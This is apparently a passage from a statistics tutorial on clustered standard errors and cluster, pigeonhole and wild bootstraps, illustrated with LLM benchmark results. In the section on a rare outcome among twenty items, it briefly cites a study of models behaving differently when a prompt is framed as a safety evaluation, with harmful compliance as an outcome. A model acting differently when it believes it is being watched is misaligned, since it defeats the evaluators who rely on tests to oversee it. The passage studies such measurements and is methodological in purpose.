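When all clusters are the same size, the clustered standard error can be computed more simply by averaging the scores in each cluster and applying the ordinary formula to the G averages. The result matches the clustered formula exactly if that formula includes the G/(G − 1) factor. The two calculations differ when cluster sizes are unequal, because the plain average of the cluster averages then estimates a different target.

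### How large the correction is in practice

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM asks each maths problem in ten languages. The last three columns below follow from Miller's figures. The ρ values for DROP and RACE-H are rough because they use the average number of questions per passage, and they are too high if some passages have many more questions than others.

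| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Variance ratio | Implied ρ | Coverage of the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 48% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 92% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 70% |

MGSM is the easiest to work through because every cluster has ten results. The clustered standard error is 1.62/0.86 = 1.88 times the naive one, so the variance is about 3.5 times as large. Setting 1 + 9ρ equal to that ratio gives ρ ≈ 0.28. Dividing 2,500 by the same ratio gives about 700, so the 2,500 answers carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. That is far more than 250, the number of problems, because a system that solves a problem in one language quite often fails it in another. Translating the problems into ten more languages would raise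 the effective sample size only to about 800, while writing 250 new problems in the existing ten languages would raise it to about 1,400.

DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but accounting for clustering triples the standard error on DROP and hardly changes it on RACE-H. This is partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. But if RACE-H had 16 per passage with its present ρ, the standard error would grow by a factor of only 1.6. Most of the difference comes from DROP's higher ρ, which could not have been predicted from the test format. The reading comprehension intervals in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models do not account for questions sharing a passage, and Miller concludes that they are probably too narrow.

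*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on industrial equipment maintenance. Its 5,180 main questions came from only 118 expert-written rules, about 44 questions per rule. Intervals computed with the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as naive ones, which implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500.

However, De Silva and colleagues report a mean ρ of 0.896 and an effective sample size of about 130, which don't fit their other results. A ρ near 0.9 would mean that models nearly always get all or none of a rule's questions right, but accuracy is exactly 0% or 100% in only 7.3% of rule-model combinations. For a model scoring 75%, the standard deviation of accuracy between rules would also be about 0.41, but they found an average of 0.222. Perhaps they instead calculated the reliability of a rule's average over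 44 questions, which would be about 0.9 here. Anyone who computes a design effect from ρ can catch this kind of mistake by checking the design effect against the clustered standard error.

Sometimes clustering changes nothing. On the Arena platform, people compare two models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering these votes by prompt left the errors the same, with a median ratio of 1.000, because hardly any prompt appears more than once. With m close to 1, the design effect is close to 1 whatever ρ is. (Several votes by one person could still be correlated, and clustering by prompt wouldn't detect that.)

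### Comparing two systems on the same items

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two systems is better. If both attempted the same items, the analyst should work with the difference on each item, dᵢ = s_A,i − s_B,i. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out, its variance is

Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

The same items tend to be hard for both systems, so the covariance between their scores is usually positive and the difference has a smaller standard error than it would if the scores were independent. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 4 points, compared with 5.7 if the scores are treated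 as independent.

When the data are clustered, we apply the calculation already described to the differences dᵢ. We subtract the mean difference d̄ from each dᵢ, add up the results within each cluster, and square each sum. We then add the squares, divide by n², and take the square root to get the standard error. If there are many clusters, an interval for the difference is d̄ ± 1.96 standard errors.

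An analyst can't correct the naive paired standard error by multiplying it by the square root of the scores' design effect, because the intraclass correlation of the differences can be far from that of the scores. Subtraction removes any cluster effect that is the same for both systems, but leaves the variation between clusters in how well A does relative to B.

Suppose each system's scores have a variance of 0.20, of which 0.06 is between passages, so ρ is 0.3. If the two systems' passage effects have a covariance of 0.055, the between-passage variance of the difference in scores is 0.06 + 0.06 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.01. If the total variance of the difference is 0.17, its ρ is about 0.06. With ten questions per passage, the design effect is 3.7 for either system's score but about 1.5 for the comparison.

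The differences between two models' scores can also be strongly clustered even if neither model's own scores are. For example, one version of a model might have had extra training on three of a benchmark's repositories, so that it passes nearly everything the other version fails on those three, while the two give the same results on all the others. Abadie and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 clusters, in which a treatment raised the outcome in half of the clusters and lowered it by the same amount in the other half. The clustered standard error of the treatment's effect was many times the ordinary one, even though the intraclass correlation of the residuals was 0.001, which is low enough to suggest that clustering could be ignored.

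In the DiagnosticIQ study, a paired test of the top two models gave p = 0.15 when the unit of analysis was the question and p = 0.51 when it was the rule. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equally good. The test statistic fell from 1.43 to 0.66, so the standard error of the difference roughly doubled. The same change increased the standard error of single scores by a factor of 3.2. The within-rule correlation ρ was therefore about 0.1 for the differences, half that for the scores.

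*Who Gets Named* applies the same reasoning to its four models, which all answered the same prompts. Correcting a comparison between models with the design effect of 5.90 would increase the standard error, when sharing prompts actually makes the comparison more precise. The correction does apply to comparisons between groups of prompts, such as prompts in two languages, because each prompt belongs to only one group. But the analyst has to compute the design effect within each group, because pooling the groups makes a real difference between the languages look like variation between prompts. In one comparison, pooling raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35. When each system attempts every task several times, the repeated attempts add another level of clustering, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) handles by computing ρ directly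 on the paired differences.

### MMLU-Pro and its fourteen subjects

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied a clustered comparison to results on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala took the ten highest-ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models with public weights, and tested the nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks.

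Kotawala used a stricter criterion than statistical significance. A pair is resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% probability, in a test with a 5% error rate. The gap must therefore be at least 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% probability). If the questions are independent, 4 of the 9 pairs are unresolved. Kotawala then multiplied the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, with ρ computed from the paired differences and the subjects as clusters, which raised the number of unresolved pairs to 6.

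For most pairs ρ was tiny, with a median of 0.001, but even values this small matter because an average subject has 859 questions. The last two columns below are calculated from Kotawala's figures.

| Ranks compared | Gap in points | ρ of differences | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clusters | Gap in standard errors, independent | Gap in standard errors, clustered |
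|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.0004 | 1.4 | 1,697 | 2,327 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 5,787 | 39,009 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.0010 | 1.9 | 13,086 | 24,632 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The two pairs that change status are ranks 4–5 and ranks 5–6. The gap between ranks 4 and 5 is by far the largest of the nine, but it varies a lot by subject. It is still significant at the 5% level after clustering, so "unresolved" doesn't mean "no evidence of a difference". The gap between ranks 5 and 6 is no longer significant, and the gap between ranks 8 and 9 is almost exactly on the threshold. All these clustered figures are rough because they rest on 14 clusters.

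They are the right figures only if the subjects are a sample of clusters. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, made the 14 subjects by merging the 57 categories of an older benchmark, MMLU. They didn't draw them from a longer list, and a second edition of MMLU-Pro would presumably have the same ones. Subjects differ in difficulty (GPT-4o scored 79.2% in psychology and 51.0% in law), so scores within a subject are correlated, but as with the languages of MGSM, correlation alone is not a reason to cluster.

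The simulation by Abadie and colleagues shows that clustering can make the standard error much too large. Their sample contained members of all 100 clusters in the population, chosen without regard to cluster. The ordinary standard error averaged 0.007, and its intervals covered the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error averaged 0.051, and its intervals covered the true effect every time.

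Kotawala also tried other ways of grouping the questions. Random groups left 4 pairs unresolved, as they should, halves of subjects left 5, and four levels of difficulty left all 9. The difficulty result shows why correlation can't determine whether to cluster by a grouping. Kotawala defined the levels by how many of the ten models answered each question correctly, so questions in the same level necessarily have similar results. But every benchmark has an easiest quarter and a hardest quarter, and repeating the evaluation would not draw four different levels.

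The count of 4 out of 9 is appropriate for the claim that one model is better than another on MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects. The naive standard error is slightly too large here, by about 2% for ranks 4 and 5, because it includes fixed differences between subjects. The count of 6 out of 9 is closer to the truth for the claim that a model is better at academic questions in general, including subjects that MMLU-Pro leaves out, if one is willing to treat its 14 hand-picked subjects as a random sample. Kotawala describes the clustered analysis as a sensitivity test, which seems right. Smaller groups, such as questions from the same exam or textbook chapter, would make better clusters, because another edition of the benchmark could easily have used different exams or chapters.

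## Resampling whole clusters

The clustered standard error works for averages, differences between averages and regression coefficients. Other statistics, such as a ranking of models, often have no convenient formula for their uncertainty. The cluster bootstrap covers these cases. It applies Hesterberg's rule to clustered data by resampling whole clusters, because the data arrived one cluster at a time.

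### The algorithm

For an evaluation with G clusters the steps are:

1. Draw G clusters at random from the G observed ones, with replacement.
2. Copy every result from each drawn cluster into an artificial dataset. A cluster drawn twice contributes all its results twice.
3. Compute the score of this dataset in exactly the same way as the original score.
4. Repeat the three steps several thousand times, and take the standard error and the percentile interval from the scores as in the ordinary bootstrap.

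In the earlier reading test, a system got 6 of 6 questions right on the first passage, then 5 of 5, 3 of 4, 1 of 3 and 1 of 2 on the other four. One draw of five passages might contain passage 1 twice and passages 3, 4 and 5 once each, which gives 17 right out of 21, or 81%. Another might contain passage 4 twice and passages 2, 3 and 5 once each, which gives 11 out of 17, or 65%.

Resampling whole clusters accounts for the correlation between questions without estimating it. If the results for questions on the same passage tend to succeed or fail together, each drawn passage adds a block of successes or failures, and the artificial scores vary widely. They vary less when the questions are unrelated, because successes and failures within a passage partly cancel. The ordinary bootstrap draws questions one at a time, which breaks up the blocks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing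 Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misaligned language models, resamples only clusters for this reason.

When clusters are the same size, the cluster bootstrap gives an average exactly the same variance as the clustered standard error formula without its G/(G − 1) correction. Each artificial score is the mean of G cluster averages, so its variance is Σ(s̄_c − s̄)²/G², where s̄_c is the average of cluster c. This equals Σr_c²/n², the square of the uncorrected clustered standard error. Field and Welsh (2007) showed in *Bootstrapping clustered data* that the method gives consistent estimates (ones that approach the truth as the data grow) under both models of clustered data they studied.

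When clusters differ in size, the number of results varies between resamples. Dividing the number of correct results by the total number in each resample keeps the score an average over items. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples the 24 source tables behind 154 test instances without changing each instance's weight in the score.

If a cluster is drawn twice, each copy also needs its own label. Otherwise any calculation that uses the labels, such as the clustered standard error in a studentised interval, will treat the two copies as one cluster of twice the size.

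### Statistics without a convenient formula

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier that flags dangerous messages. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous messages that it flags. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 isn't an average of item scores, so the usual formulas for a proportion don't apply. With the cluster bootstrap, the evaluator recomputes F1 on each resampled dataset. The same method works for a fitted curve, which the evaluator refits each time, and for a ranking, where the evaluator ranks the models again and counts how often each one comes first. All the models have to be scored on the same drawn clusters, because separate draws would discard the covariance that makes paired comparisons precise.

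Kotawala used the method on the number of unresolved pairs among neighbours in the MMLU-Pro ranking. With subjects as clusters, 6 of the 9 pairs were unresolved in the full data. Kotawala redrew the 14 subjects 1,000 times and found 6 unresolved pairs in 55.0% of the draws and 5 in 44.9%. The pair that changes status is probably ranks 4 and 5, which was only just unresolved in the full data. The spread across draws understates the uncertainty, because Kotawala held the models' scores fixed and varied only the clustering.

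The cluster bootstrap needs the individual results. For one set of measurements, *Emergent Misalignment* had kept only the overall rate among 670 answers to 52 prompts. It therefore reports a Wilson interval with n = 52, which treats all answers to a prompt as identical. This interval is safe but probably too wide. If the correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt were 0.25, the 670 answers would carry as much information as about 170 independent ones, and the interval would be about 1.8 times as wide as necessary.

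### Many clusters, none dominant

The cluster bootstrap uses the observed clusters to stand in for all the clusters that might have been drawn, which is a poor approximation when there are few of them. Hesterberg's coverage figures for small samples apply with the number of clusters, G, as the sample size, so ten clusters give about 90% coverage even when the cluster averages follow a normal distribution. Coverage can be much lower for benchmarks built from one to ten sources. Having few clusters is also a problem for the clustered formula. Cameron and colleagues (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can reject too often with 5 to 30 clusters.

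A dominant cluster causes a similar problem. In the earlier benchmark, 55 tasks come from one repository and five from each of nine others. The large repository is missing from 35% of the artificial datasets, which leaves only tasks from the small ones. In 26% it appears at least twice, and two copies make up 110 of 150 tasks. The artificial scores therefore depend mostly on how many copies of this repository each draw contains. They can't show how the model would have scored on another repository of that size, because the data contain only one.

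### Resampling within clusters as well

After drawing a cluster of m items, the two-stage bootstrap draws m items from that cluster with replacement. The first stage already accounts for the effect of chance on both the clusters and the items within them, so the second is not needed, though resampling at both levels seems natural.

Let B be the variance between clusters and W the variance within them, from items and runs together. For G clusters of m items each, the true variance of the score is

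B/G + W/(Gm)

The observed average of a cluster differs from the overall mean partly because the cluster is easy or hard (variance B) and partly because of which items it happened to contain and how the runs went (variance W/m). When the cluster bootstrap redraws these averages, it therefore reproduces both parts. On average its variance is

(1 − 1/G) · [ B/G + W/(Gm) ]

The second stage then adds almost all of the within-cluster part again:

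(1 − 1/G) · [ B/G + W/(Gm) ] + (1 − 1/m) · W/(Gm)

Pons (2007) derives essentially this result in *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling*. In Pons's version, the second stage draws m − 1 items from each cluster, which removes the factor of 1 − 1/m, so the whole within-cluster part is counted twice. Pons calls the two-stage method "unsuitable" for this purpose.

In the example of ten repositories with ten tasks each, B is 0.03 and W is 0.21. The true standard error is 7.1 points, while the cluster bootstrap gives about 6.8 and the two-stage bootstrap about 8.0. With many clusters, the two-stage standard error is too large by the following amounts.

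| Items per cluster | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| 30 | 40% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 41% | 4% | 0.5% |

Double counting has a large effect when clusters are small or the observations within them are weakly correlated, but little effect when clusters are large and strongly correlated internally, because variation between clusters then dominates.

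Resampling again within each chosen cluster also distorts estimates of ρ. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) points out that this second stage can pick the same observation twice, which makes the cluster look more uniform than it is. In a cluster of m items, two draws are the same item with probability 1/m, so the correlation between them is about ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. If each cluster held two unrelated items, their correlation would appear to be 0.5 instead of 0. The paper recommends the cluster bootstrap instead and, for data with three levels, resampling only the top-level units.

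### Simulations of texts nested in people

Anglin compared the two bootstraps for classifiers tested on several texts per person. The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The probability of a correct classification varied between people, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which implies a ρ of about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and repeated this 1,000 times for every number of people.

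Anglin's repair for high scores adds one artificial success and one artificial failure. The version for nested data adds an artificial person with two texts, one classified correctly and one incorrectly. For F1, the artificial person has four texts: a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative. The bootstrap then resamples this person like any other.

| Method | About 3 texts per person | About 30 texts per person |
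|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap, repaired | About 92% | Too low |
| Cluster bootstrap | Too low | Always below 95%, and below 90% with fewer than 20 people |
| Cluster bootstrap, repaired | Close to 95% | 91.7% with 20 people |
| Two-stage bootstrap, repaired | Above 95% throughout | 94.7% with 20 people |
| Agresti–Coull with adjusted sample size | About 95% | 94.7% with 20 people |

The last method replaces n with the effective sample size multiplied by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding multiplier from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 people, t is 2.09, so this factor reduces the effective sample size by another 12%. Without the factor, coverage was 93.0% with 20 people and 30 texts each. The plain Agresti–Coull interval, which ignores clustering, covered the true rate only about 65% of the time when people supplied 30 texts each.

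Anglin recommends the repaired cluster bootstrap when there are about three texts per person. With more texts per person, Anglin recommends the adjusted formula, or the repaired two-stage bootstrap for metrics without a formula, such as F1.

The two-stage bootstrap does well with 30 texts per person, apparently because two errors cancel. With 20 people, double counting makes its standard error about 7% too large by the variance formulas above, which offsets the missing small-sample correction. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of 2.10 true standard errors on each side, almost exactly the 2.09 that the t distribution requires. With three texts per person, the standard error is 20% too large, so the interval is too wide. With a very large number of people, there is no small-sample error to offset, and the same calculation puts the method's coverage at about 97% for 30 texts per person and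 98% for three.

So the recommendation to use two stages for larger clusters shouldn't be extended far beyond Anglin's settings, which have only one value of ρ and one average accuracy. The effect of adding the artificial person also depends on the size of the dataset. With 20 people and a score of 90%, it lowers the centre of the interval by 1.3 points if each person supplies three texts, but by only 0.1 points if each supplies 30. This may be why it repaired the cluster bootstrap with three texts per person but not with 30.

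### Pairs or contexts

Resampling larger units doesn't always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models propose research ideas. They assembled 200 contexts, each a set of four related papers, and had every model write one proposal per context. Another model then judged all six pairs of proposals in each context, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because six share each context and each proposal appears in three.

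In their main analysis, they resampled the 1,200 pairs. When they resampled the 200 contexts instead, the intervals for the models' strengths were 11% to 27% wider. The variance was therefore 1.2 to 1.6 times as large, and the 1,200 pairs carried about as much information as 750 to 970 independent ones.

All 10,000 artificial datasets gave the same ranking under both analyses because the gaps between the models are large. GPT-5.2 had a strength of 1.26 (reported interval 1.14 to 1.40), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strength of 0.74 (0.62 to 0.87). These intervals come from the analysis that gave narrower intervals, but they would not overlap even if both were 27% wider, and neither would those of the two weaker models.

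Neither bootstrap measures uncertainty about the judge. In 250 of the 1,200 pairs, the judge's verdict depended on which proposal came first or included a tie. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of the ranking. Resolving them all in the least favourable way could swap first and second place, or third and fourth.

### A rare outcome among twenty items

The studentised interval is often more accurate for small samples, but it needs a reliable standard error for every artificial dataset. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether language models behave differently when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. One analysis tested whether post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, had changed this effect. It used 20 items with 84 responses each, split between versions of one model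 from before and after post-training.

The p-values below come from a logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

| Outcome | Clustered formula | Studentised cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Harmful compliance | 0.025 | 0.18 |

For refusals, which were common, the two methods give nearly the same result. Harmful compliance was rare after post-training, with 48 cases in 840 responses, and a single item produced 29 of them. That item is missing from 36% of the artificial datasets, and some of these contain hardly any harmful responses from the trained model. The regression failed in 26 of 1,000 draws, and Burnat and Davidson excluded those draws. In others it ran but returned an unstable standard error. The studentised statistic divides by that standard error, so a standard error close to zero makes the statistic very large and raises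 the p-value.

Burnat and Davidson keep the p-value of 0.025 as their main result, noting that the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the draws, so the coefficient was much steadier than its standard error. But the clustered formula is also unreliable with 20 clusters when one of them supplies most of the events. Excluding the failed draws isn't neutral either, since they failed because harmful responses were scarce. The evidence for an effect on harmful compliance is weaker than 0.025 suggests, and adding items would help far more than computing the p-value another way.

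### Data grouped in two ways

Sometimes results have two sets of clusters, neither nested inside the other. Suppose 20 raters each judge the same 100 answers as acceptable or not. Judgments of the same answer are correlated because they depend on how good the answer is, and judgments by the same rater are correlated because they depend on how strict the rater is. Grouping by answer puts a strict rater's judgments into 100 clusters, which the clustered standard error wrongly treats as independent.

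Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, proposed a standard error for such data:

V = V_answer + V_rater − V_both

V_answer is the clustered variance with answers as clusters, V_rater uses raters as clusters, and V_both uses each combination of answer and rater as a cluster. V_answer includes the covariance of every pair of judgments that share an answer, and V_rater does the same for pairs that share a rater. Pairs that share both are counted twice, so the formula subtracts V_both. If each rater judges each answer at most once, V_both is the naive variance.

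Suppose a judgment's variance of 0.24 consists of 0.10 between answers, 0.02 between raters and 0.12 specific to each answer-rater pair. With 100 answers each judged by the same 20 raters, the true variance of the average is 0.10/100 + 0.02/20 + 0.12/2,000, so the standard error is 4.5 points. The methods give roughly the following results.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Naive formula | 1.1 points |
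| Clustered by answer | 3.2 points |
| Clustered by rater | 3.2 points |
| Two-way formula | 4.4 points |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 4.6 points |

The naive 95% interval would cover the true value only 36% of the time. Raters account for a twelfth of the variance of a single judgment, but because there are only 20 of them, they contribute as much to the error of the average as the answers do. Whether the interval should include variation between raters depends on the target population. If the claim concerns only these 20 raters, clustering by answer is enough.

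The two-way formula can give a negative variance because it subtracts a term. Suppose two raters judge two answers, and each rater accepts only the answer that the other rejects. The residuals sum to zero for every answer and every rater, so the first two terms are zero and V is −0.0625. This is an extreme case, but in general the formula needs many clusters of both kinds.

The pigeonhole bootstrap, the last method in the table, avoids negative variances. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes it for a table with R rows and C columns:

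1. Draw R rows with replacement.
2. Independently draw C columns with replacement.
3. Keep every result where a drawn row meets a drawn column, and compute the score.
4. Repeat many times.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates the third step. If a draw contains one participant twice and one test item three times, every result for that participant on that item appears six times, so five original results become 30.

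For a complete table with many rows and columns, Owen's variance for this bootstrap is close to V_answer + V_rater + V_both. It adds the term that the two-way formula subtracts, so it tends to be slightly too large. A result's weight in an artificial dataset is the product of two counts, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. The product has a variance of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the method counts the noise specific to each combination about three times. This hardly matters in the example because that noise makes up only 3% of the true variance of the average.

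Owen cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for this kind of data, even for the variance of a simple mean in a complete table. Menzel proves in *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions* that no procedure can estimate the distribution of the mean with uniform accuracy over all forms of two-way dependence, however large the sample. But Menzel also offers a bootstrap that adapts to the data and is consistent for any one fixed distribution. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole method is valid in large samples for means and for smooth statistics built from them. Owen's own result requires many rows and many columns, none of which holds a large share of the data.

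Ignoring the clusters can make the estimated variance far too small. Owen's example is a set of 100 million Netflix ratings, from 480,189 customers on 17,770 films. The ordinary bootstrap understates the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of Σn_f²/N, where n_f is the number of ratings of film f and N is the total number of ratings. This is the same size-weighted average that replaces m in the design effect when clusters are unequal. Here it is about 56,200, compared with a simple average of about 5,700 ratings per film.

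Owen also tested whether the pigeonhole bootstrap could still detect a small effect in these data. Ratings averaged 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. Across ten artificial datasets, the average difference was about eight times its standard deviation, so chance variation in films and customers is very unlikely to explain it.

Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the idea to any number of groupings. They give each row and column an independent random weight, such as 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of drawing rows and columns, and weight each result by the product of its weights. The method overcounts noise more as the number of groupings grows. With three, such as answers, raters and prompt wordings, it counts the noise specific to each combination about seven times.

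AI evaluations often have this crossed structure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data that 53 graduate students collected by running models on 394 shared test questions. It tested whether a model that repeats the same answer is more likely to be right. Ding resampled students and then questions within each student, and separately resampled questions alone. The two methods could give very different intervals. For one small model on competition mathematics, the correlation was 0.47, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.64 from the first method and 0.38 to 0.54 from the second.

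Neither scheme covers both sources of dependence at once. But the intervals for all twelve correlations in the study were above zero under both schemes. Adding the two variances without subtracting anything would still leave them all above zero, with the lowest limit at about 0.03.

AI judges pose a harder problem because there are usually few of them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 responses, using five prompt wordings, three temperature settings (which control randomness) and eight repetitions. The judges mostly agreed on the overall rate of safe responses but disagreed about which ones were unsafe. These disagreements accounted for 43.9% of the total variance, and prompt wording accounted for less than 5%. Intervals that ignored judges and prompts covered the true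 value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included them.

Messing obtained the wider intervals by estimating each component of the variance with a statistical model and calculating the standard error from those estimates. Resampling the judges wouldn't have worked well, because three judges are far too few to represent a population of judges and the pigeonhole bootstrap would have inflated the largest component of the variance.

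## Few or uneven clusters and the wild bootstrap

The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both need many clusters, none of them dominant. On a benchmark with ten sources, or with half its items from one source, both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow. For averages and regressions, there are better formulas, and there is also the wild bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every artificial dataset.

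### How a large cluster hides its own error

The clustered standard error tends to be too small because each cluster pulls the observed mean towards its own results. A large cluster pulls hardest, so its residuals shrink the most. Let w_c be the share of all items that belong to cluster c, and V_c the true variance of the cluster's total score. The squared residual sums should add up to ΣV_c. On average they add up to

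Σ V_c · (1 − 2w_c + Σ w_k²)

With G equal clusters, the factor in brackets is 1 − 1/G for every cluster, and multiplying by the usual G/(G − 1) corrects it exactly, but this doesn't work when clusters are unequal. In the earlier benchmark with 55 tasks from one repository and five from each of nine others, the factor is 0.225 for the large repository and 1.225 for each small one. If all tasks in each repository succeed or fail together, the large repository contributes 93% of the true variance, and the formula omits more than three-quarters of that contribution. Even after multiplication by 10/9, the estimated variance averages only 33% of the true variance.

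Adding small clusters doesn't help. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which one cluster holds half the sample. Tests with a nominal error rate of 5% do worse as the number of clusters grows, and with 201 clusters they reject a true hypothesis almost half the time. Very small clusters do no harm in themselves, but they add little. A sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample of 25, and one with 5 large and 15 tiny behaves like a sample of 5. Because 20 clusters can be enough in favourable cases and 200 too few in bad ones, MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold, such as 50 clusters, for trusting the ordinary clustered formula.

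A comparison between two sets of clusters can fail in the same way. Suppose an evaluator gives a new debugging tool to one repository out of ten and compares its pass rate with that of the other nine. The estimated pass rate with the tool is that repository's average, so its residuals sum to zero. The repository therefore contributes nothing to the standard error, even though it is the main source of uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more.

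### The t distribution and the CR2 adjustment

The simplest correction is to replace 1.96 with the multiplier from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows this multiplier and the coverage that results from keeping 1.96. Both are for equal clusters with normally distributed totals, with the G/(G − 1) factor already applied.

| Clusters | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Coverage with 1.96 instead |
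|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 87.8% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 91.8% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 93.5% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 94.4% |

For unequal clusters the standard error itself needs repair. The CR2 adjustment enlarges each cluster's residual sum according to how strongly that cluster pulled on the fit. For a mean, it divides r_c by √(1 − w_c):

SE_CR2 = √( Σ r_c² / (1 − w_c) ) / n

In a regression, a matrix calculated from the predictors replaces the divisor. If the results are uncorrelated and equally noisy, CR2 gives the right variance on average, whatever the cluster sizes. A stronger version, CR3, divides by 1 − w_c instead of its square root and multiplies the variance by (G − 1)/G. The resulting variance is based on how far the mean moves when you leave out each cluster in turn.

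The choice of correction hardly matters for the reading test, because its five passages are similar in size, with two to six questions each. The standard error is 12.2 points with the G/(G − 1) factor, 12.4 with CR2 and 12.6 with CR3. But the choice matters a great deal for the benchmark with the 55-task repository. In the extreme case where each repository's tasks succeed or fail together, CR2 raises the average variance estimate from 33% of the true variance to 55%, and CR3 raises it to 102%. This fits the simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues review, where CR3 usually gives the most reliable tests.

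A variance estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single evaluation. When one repository dominates, the estimate is mostly one squared number, which may be near zero by chance. The usual response is to lower the degrees of freedom. In 2002, Bell and McCaffrey proposed choosing the degrees of freedom of a t distribution based on the spread of the CR2 estimate. Their calculation gives the correct 9 degrees of freedom for ten equal clusters. For the uneven benchmark it gives 2.8, which raises the multiplier from 2.26 to about 3.3. But 2.8 is still too high here, because the calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Using the true variances of the extreme case would give 1.3.

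### The wild bootstrap for unequal noise

The wild bootstrap began as a method for regressions in which some observations are noisier than others. Wu proposed it in 1986, and Liu and Mammen developed it over the following years. In the earlier example of scores fitted against task length, shuffling the residuals moved the noise of long tasks onto medium ones. The wild bootstrap leaves each residual where it is and randomises only its sign or scale:

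y*ᵢ = fittedᵢ + vᵢ · eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the residual of observation i, and vᵢ is a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn anew for each observation in each artificial dataset. The simplest choice is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A long task with a residual of 0.3 then appears 0.3 above the line in about half the datasets and 0.3 below it in the rest, while a medium task with a residual of 0.1 is always 0.1 above or below the line.

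As with the clustered standard error, no single squared residual has to be accurate. With xᵢ as the length of task i, the variance of the artificial slopes is

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² eᵢ² / [ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]²

Each squared residual counts in proportion to its observation's influence on the slope, so the noise at the two ends gets the right weight. With many tasks, this weighting removes the ordinary formula's 13% shortfall.

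Weights of ±1 reproduce the size of each residual but erase any skew, since they make positive and negative errors equally common. Mammen's alternative is a weight of −0.618 with probability 0.724 and 1.618 otherwise, which preserves skew but exaggerates extreme values. No weight v with a mean of zero can preserve the second, third and fourth moments of skewed errors. Preserving the second and fourth requires v² to always equal 1, so v must be 1 or −1 with equal probability, which makes its third moment zero. The statistics package Stata offers both kinds of weight and uses ±1 by default.

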